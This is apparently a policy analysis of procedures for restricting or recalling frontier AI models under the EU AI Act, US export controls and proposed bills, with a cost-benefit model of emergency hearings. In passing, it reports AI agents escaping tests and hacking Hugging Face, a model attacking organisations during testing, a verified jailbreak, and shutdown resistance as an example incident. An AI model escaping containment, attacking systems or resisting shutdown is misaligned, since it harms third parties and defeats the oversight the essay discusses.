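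Cases under other EU technology laws show what to expect. The Digital Markets Act also presumes from a company's size that special duties apply to it, and lets the company argue otherwise. The Commission rejected such arguments from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in September 2023. ByteDance sued in November, failed in February 2024 to get the decision suspended, and lost the case in July under a fast-track procedure. Zalando, a German online retailer, sued in June 2023 over its designation as a "very large" platform under the Digital Services Act, and lost in September 2025. Amazon won a partial suspension of its duties under that law in 2023, but a judge at the Court of Justice overturned it six months later.

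EU judges also give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they check its facts, its reasons and whether it followed the procedure. That is more review than Anthropic could have obtained from an American court in an ordinary challenge to the June 12 letter. If the dispute is over a fine, the court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no designation, successful objection or court case under these articles seems to be public, and the Commission does not appear to have published its list. It has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August. The Commission says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use formal powers if those fall short. A developer that changes its model after such a dialogue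 has no decision to challenge, much like OpenAI in June.

According to Cornelißen, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers in late August. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was replying to a journalist's question about OpenAI's AI agents, which had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. It is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

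A developer may first dispute whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from tests. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and require developers to manage systemic risks from then on. That reading is easier to defend for models that developers later sold in the EU than for ones they never released.

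### Does the threshold pick out the right models?

Developers can check before training whether a model will exceed the EU's threshold, as they could with BIS's 2025 threshold. But the number of operations used in training is a poor guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a model below the threshold in 2027 may be more dangerous than one that was above it in 2024. The threshold also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

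The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany had pressed for this by July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, also supported a revision. The Commission included a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to a change by April. If it changes the threshold often, developers will lose some of the certainty that a fixed number gives them.

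The Commission can correct these errors one model at a time through designation and objection, if it has enough staff. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It could struggle if dozens of developers objected at once while it was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

A slow correction is tolerable for a classification, because a developer wrongly placed in the class pays for unnecessary tests and reports but its customers may never notice. The developer of a wrongly recalled model loses its customers at once, and a judgment in 2029 will not bring many of them back. Yet the Act's criteria are much vaguer for a recall than for a classification. No published figure or test shows when a model is dangerous enough to recall, so a developer arguing over whether a recall is "necessary and appropriate" would have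 little more to go on than Anthropic had with "unacceptable risk".

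## How much right to contest is compatible with acting fast?

The EU gives a developer at least 10 working days to answer before a recall, unless the Commission considers the danger urgent. American officials also relied on urgency in June, so the hardest cases are those with no time for an ordinary hearing. In such cases, laws on food, medicines and aviation let officials act at once but require them to hear the other side afterward, sometimes within days.

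### The argument for light procedure

A model that helps people break into computer systems can do harm the same day someone gets past its safeguards. In June the government thought this could happen. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Cyber Director Cairncross told Amodei the NSA had verified the jailbreak. Officials who believe a jailbreak has been verified have little reason to spend a week exchanging briefs. A stronger example came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. Days later two House members introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

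Publishing a model's weights raises the stakes further because nobody can recall them. But developers usually plan publication well ahead. If they had to tell the government the date, officials could hold a hearing first, which would make publication one of the easiest decisions to contest in time, even though it is the least reversible. The government has a greater need to act before a hearing when a model is hosted, as Fable 5 is. It can have the developer switch the model off and later restore it, though users keep any attack code they have already obtained.

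Some evidence also has to stay out of a public order, either to protect its source or because the prompts that prove a jailbreak works would also show readers how to use it.

The last argument is that government is slower than the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the technology to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and government to Treebeard, a tree who needs a day to say hello to another tree. According to Mark and Scher, White House reviewers can spend up to 90 days on a draft rule, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment (or 180 if the rule is complex), and the reviewers can take another 90 days over the final version. Together these stages take between 7 and 12 months, not counting the time an agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments.

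Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the White House review, and note that Congress could also waive the comment period. This would help an agency keep a technical threshold current, but it would not determine how soon a company can contest an order against its own model. An exemption also does not ensure that an agency writes rules. Congress exempted BIS from the APA's comment requirement in 2018, but BIS still had no current standard for models when the June emergency came.

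### The argument for strong procedure

An official who leaves a dangerous model running may have to explain an attack to Congress. If she shuts down a harmless one, the developer and its customers bear the loss, and the government ordinarily owes them nothing. Even an honest and competent official will therefore tend to order too many shutdowns. A hearing at least shows her what the developer and its customers would lose.

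Some officials will be dishonest. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. He objected that the Commerce Department had acted after release, without formal testing or agreed thresholds, and that its feud with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge.

A government that controls a model can also come to control what the model tells people. The Center for American Progress fears secret demands for this kind of control, and points to the administration's earlier order against "woke AI". Even without a demand, a company that expects to need clearance for its next model has a reason to stop criticising the officials who grant it.

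Users and defenders lose as well. The Glasswing partners went without Mythos 5 for at least two weeks while attackers could still use other companies' models.

These critics mostly accept that government needs some power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may have to give the president that power temporarily, if it comes with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn the decision.

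### Amodei's proposal

Two days before the June letter, Amodei called for a power much like the one Lutnick then claimed, but with limits. He wanted regulators to treat the strongest models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a power to block or reverse a release. The power would cover only four risks:

- cyberattacks
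- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) suggested forms that protection could take. An agency might have to sue the developer instead of issuing an order itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found significant risk, and be required to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Anthropic was unsure of the right balance, so it offered these as options to combine.

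Limiting the grounds for action to listed violations would have made the most difference in June. The government could not have acted on a telephone call from Amazon's chief executive until a formal assessment confirmed the danger. This would guard against restrictions based on rumours or prompted by rivals, but it would work badly when the assessor has missed a flaw that somebody else finds a week later.

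Forecast International argues that the essay might have weakened Anthropic in court, because Commerce had acted on one of Amodei's four risks and arguably on a third party's findings. The first point has some force. The second is weak, because the findings came from Amazon, which was an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, and nobody had appointed it to assess the model against a standard.

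Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted a different complaint, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this because it would apply only to developers that have trained a model on more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. Small companies would be exempt, but compliance costs would burden a company that had just crossed the thresholds more than they would burden Anthropic.

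Under OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator's report that can't stop a release needs much less procedure around it. But officials who read an alarming report would still want to act, probably by using an export-control letter.

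### Fields where officials act first

American law has several procedures for urgent danger, and they differ mainly in how soon the hearing comes and who conducts it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to stop distributing a food if there is a reasonable probability that it is contaminated and will cause serious illness or death. Under section 350l of Title 21, the FDA must first invite the company to stop and recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses and the FDA orders it to stop, the company gets an informal hearing within two days. The FDA can order a recall only after that hearing, and only the head of the agency can give the order, so a junior official cannot start a recall by mistake. The weakness of this process is that the FDA hears the company's objections to the FDA's own order.

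Section 355(e) of the same title lets the Secretary of Health suspend a drug's approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must decide personally, give prompt notice and offer an expedited hearing, but the statute sets no deadline for either the notice or the hearing. In 1977 the Secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The final decision to withdraw the drug came more than a year later. An AI model kept offline that long would probably lose most of its value before its developer got a final decision.

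Aviation has the best model for outside review. If the FAA issues an emergency order suspending a pilot's or airline's certificate, section 44709 of Title 49 gives the holder 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order stops applying while the ordinary appeal continues, and the board must decide that appeal within 60 days.

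This protection applies to certificate holders. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it used a different power, which has no five-day review, and the aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Restricting a model is more like grounding a type of aircraft than suspending a pilot, so Amodei's comparison with the FAA is less reassuring for developers than it first seems.

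Courts also act before hearing both sides. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts at most 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause. The other party can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. Whoever requests the order must normally put up money to compensate the other party if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government doesn't have to.

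### Two bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply this pattern to AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on 23 July, and it has backers from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

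The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means, roughly, a present danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
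2. He issues a provisional order that describes the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would be enough.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer sees everything he relied on, and he must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. He can renew it with new findings.

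Lutnick gave Anthropic almost none of this in June. Still, the bill has a serious gap, because no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it, and may not cover a claim that he used a valid law to punish a critic. He could take a model offline for up to 45 days and then let the order lapse, and no judge would consider his reasons. He could not repeat the order on the same facts, but he might find new facts when the developer released its next model.

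The definition of risk would also have affected Anthropic's best argument. The bill excludes information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", so evidence that OpenAI's or Moonshot's model gave the same answers would not qualify. But another passage requires assistance "that is not publicly available", and help from a competitor's public model is arguably available. A hearing officer would have to decide which passage governs.

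The bill would bar officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another June 12 letter. But Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could do the same and claim to be acting on different grounds.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to act after a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. These are the same deadlines as in aviation, but the official who gave the order would also review it, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not respond. The developer could then go to the D.C. Circuit.

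The order would have to be proportionate, and the bill allows for lighter measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These limit the harm from a mistaken order more than any hearing can. But the bill would probably not have applied in June, because it excludes events during structured testing and requires an incident to have already happened.

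### The deadlines placed on June 2026

The table shows how each procedure would have applied to the order that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It assumes that the developer would have asked for review on the last permitted day, except under the FRONTIER Act, where it would have asked for a hearing on 13 June.

| Procedure | Developer must ask by | Answer due | Who answers | When the order lapses |
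|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | No later than the hearing | Hearing by 14 June | The FDA | No fixed date |
| Drug approval | No fixed date in the statute | "Expedited", with no date | The health department | No fixed date |
| Aviation emergency | 14 June | 19 June on the emergency; mid-August on the whole case | A separate agency | No fixed date |
| Temporary restraining order | Any time, on two days' notice | As soon as the judge can hear it | A judge | 26 June, or 10 July if extended |
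| FRONTIER Act | 22 June | 13 July | The Secretary or his hearing officer | 20 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 14 June | 19 June | The Secretary | No fixed date |
| Existing BIS appeal | 27 July | "Within a reasonable time" | The head of BIS | No fixed date |

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. An aviation-style review would have ended on 19 June, and a judge's temporary order would have expired on 26 June unless Commerce had presented enough evidence to extend it. The FRONTIER Act hearing would have come almost two weeks after the controls ended. Anthropic would have done better to ask the Secretary to rescind the order, because the bill gives him 14 days to answer. If Anthropic had asked on 13 June, his answer would have been due by 27 June.

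BIS's rules give a company 45 days to file an appeal, while the bill limits a provisional order to 45 days. On the June dates, Anthropic could have filed its appeal with BIS on the same day that an order under the bill would have expired.

A 48-hour deadline can also be too short. In June, it would have passed on a Sunday evening, while Anthropic's engineers were still running the comparison that became the company's best evidence. A right to quick review helps only if the developer can add evidence afterwards.

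### What a prompt hearing is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows when a suspension is worth its cost. Suppose that one in ten reports like Amazon's reveals a real danger, that a real danger causes $200 million of damage each day the model stays online, and that switching the model off costs its developer and customers $15 million a day.

Leaving the model online therefore causes an expected $20 million of damage a day (a tenth of $200 million). Suspending it costs $15 million a day, so suspension saves $5 million a day on average. Suspension breaks even at a 7.5 per cent chance of danger (15/200), so officials can be right to suspend a model that is probably harmless.

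But nine in ten of these suspensions turn out to be unnecessary. If every suspension lasts 18 days, the average saving is 18 × $5 million, or $90 million. Suppose a hearing on the third day shows whether the model is harmless. A harmless model then comes back 15 days sooner, which saves 15 × $15 million, or $225 million. Since this happens nine times out of ten, the hearing saves about $202 million on average, more than twice what the suspension saves without one.

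Real hearings make mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 suspended models are dangerous, a hearing that releases 80 per cent of the harmless models and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones will release 720 harmless models and 10 dangerous ones. Each released model then has a 1.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, so its expected damage is $2.7 million a day, well below the $15 million that people save by having it back. Even with these mistakes, the hearing is worth about $134 million on average.

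The answer changes if a real danger does $2 billion of damage a day. The same 1.4 per cent chance means $27 million of expected damage a day, more than the $15 million saved, so the reviewer should have kept those models offline. The break-even chance falls to 0.75 per cent. At these stakes, a reviewer who released every model that was probably safe would do great harm.

A reviewer therefore needs a standard of proof that accounts for how bad the harm could be. The FRONTIER Act's requirement of "adequate evidence" may be loose enough to allow this. The calculation also helps in deciding whether to warn the developer before acting. Waiting four hours for the developer's written answer, roughly the gap between Commerce's telephone call and its letter, would cost less than $1 million on the first figures and about $31 million on the second.

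### What an emergency order should include

Developers can prepare for a review if the criteria are published, but the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models. The best objection to publishing is that developers could aim to stay just under a published threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip, and that the threshold may miss a new kind of danger. Officials could instead publish the severity scale and the kinds of findings that justify an order, while keeping the test questions secret. The FRONTIER Act discourages them from publishing, because the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if he has published methods for making one.

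Officials who must give written reasons in a hurry may produce boilerplate, and a detailed explanation could spread the jailbreak. The government can solve both problems by giving the developer a short confidential statement on the first day and a fuller one within a week or so. The first statement should identify the technique, the evidence and what would end the restriction. Lutnick's letter included none of these.

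An automatic expiry date makes officials decide again with better information. It also suits some reasons for a restriction better than a finding of fault does. Transformer cites an official who told Axios in June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. An order for that purpose could have had an end date from the start. However, a developer might wait for the order to expire instead of repairing its model, and officials might renew the order out of habit. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses habitual renewal, because it requires a new written finding for each 90-day renewal but doesn't limit the number of renewals.

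**Independent technical review.** CAISI has the skills to check a jailbreak, but it belongs to the department that sent the June letter. Independent reviewers would be more credible, though few people can do this work and many of them have ties to a developer. Anthropic suggests that regulators rate private evaluators and assign them at random, so that companies can't choose the most lenient. The FRONTIER Act would license such evaluators and make them report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the weakness, so a cautious evaluator would warn too often. A second reviewer should check each warning before or soon after the government acts on it.

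Lawyers with security clearances can challenge secret evidence that their clients may not see. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's due process rights by failing to consider giving it an unclassified summary or giving a cleared lawyer access to the evidence. An AI developer's cleared lawyer could test whether intelligence about a China-linked customer concerned the customer the government named. But the lawyer could not discuss the evidence freely with the engineers who understand the model, and the government decides who holds a clearance. It revoked the lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance in retaliation for his work. A standing group of court-appointed lawyers would be harder to punish and would be ready on the first day of a case.

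Restricting one model does little for safety while rivals with the same abilities stay online. But under a strict rule of equal treatment, officials with evidence against one model would have to test all the others before acting, or else stop them all. Instead, officials could restrict the first model at once and have perhaps two weeks to test its nearest rivals, then either restrict those too or explain in writing why not. This deadline would have applied to Kessler's unanswered question about whether Commerce had tested other models.

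**Standing for customers.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require the developer to notify users of an order, but only the developer could contest it. The developer may not argue users' case forcefully if it wants to stay on good terms with the government. A hearing for every user is impractical, so customers could instead request exemptions in writing, with quick decisions for hospitals, security teams and others with urgent work. The FRONTIER Act would allow such exemptions, since an order can apply to particular people or uses, but it gives customers no right to request one.
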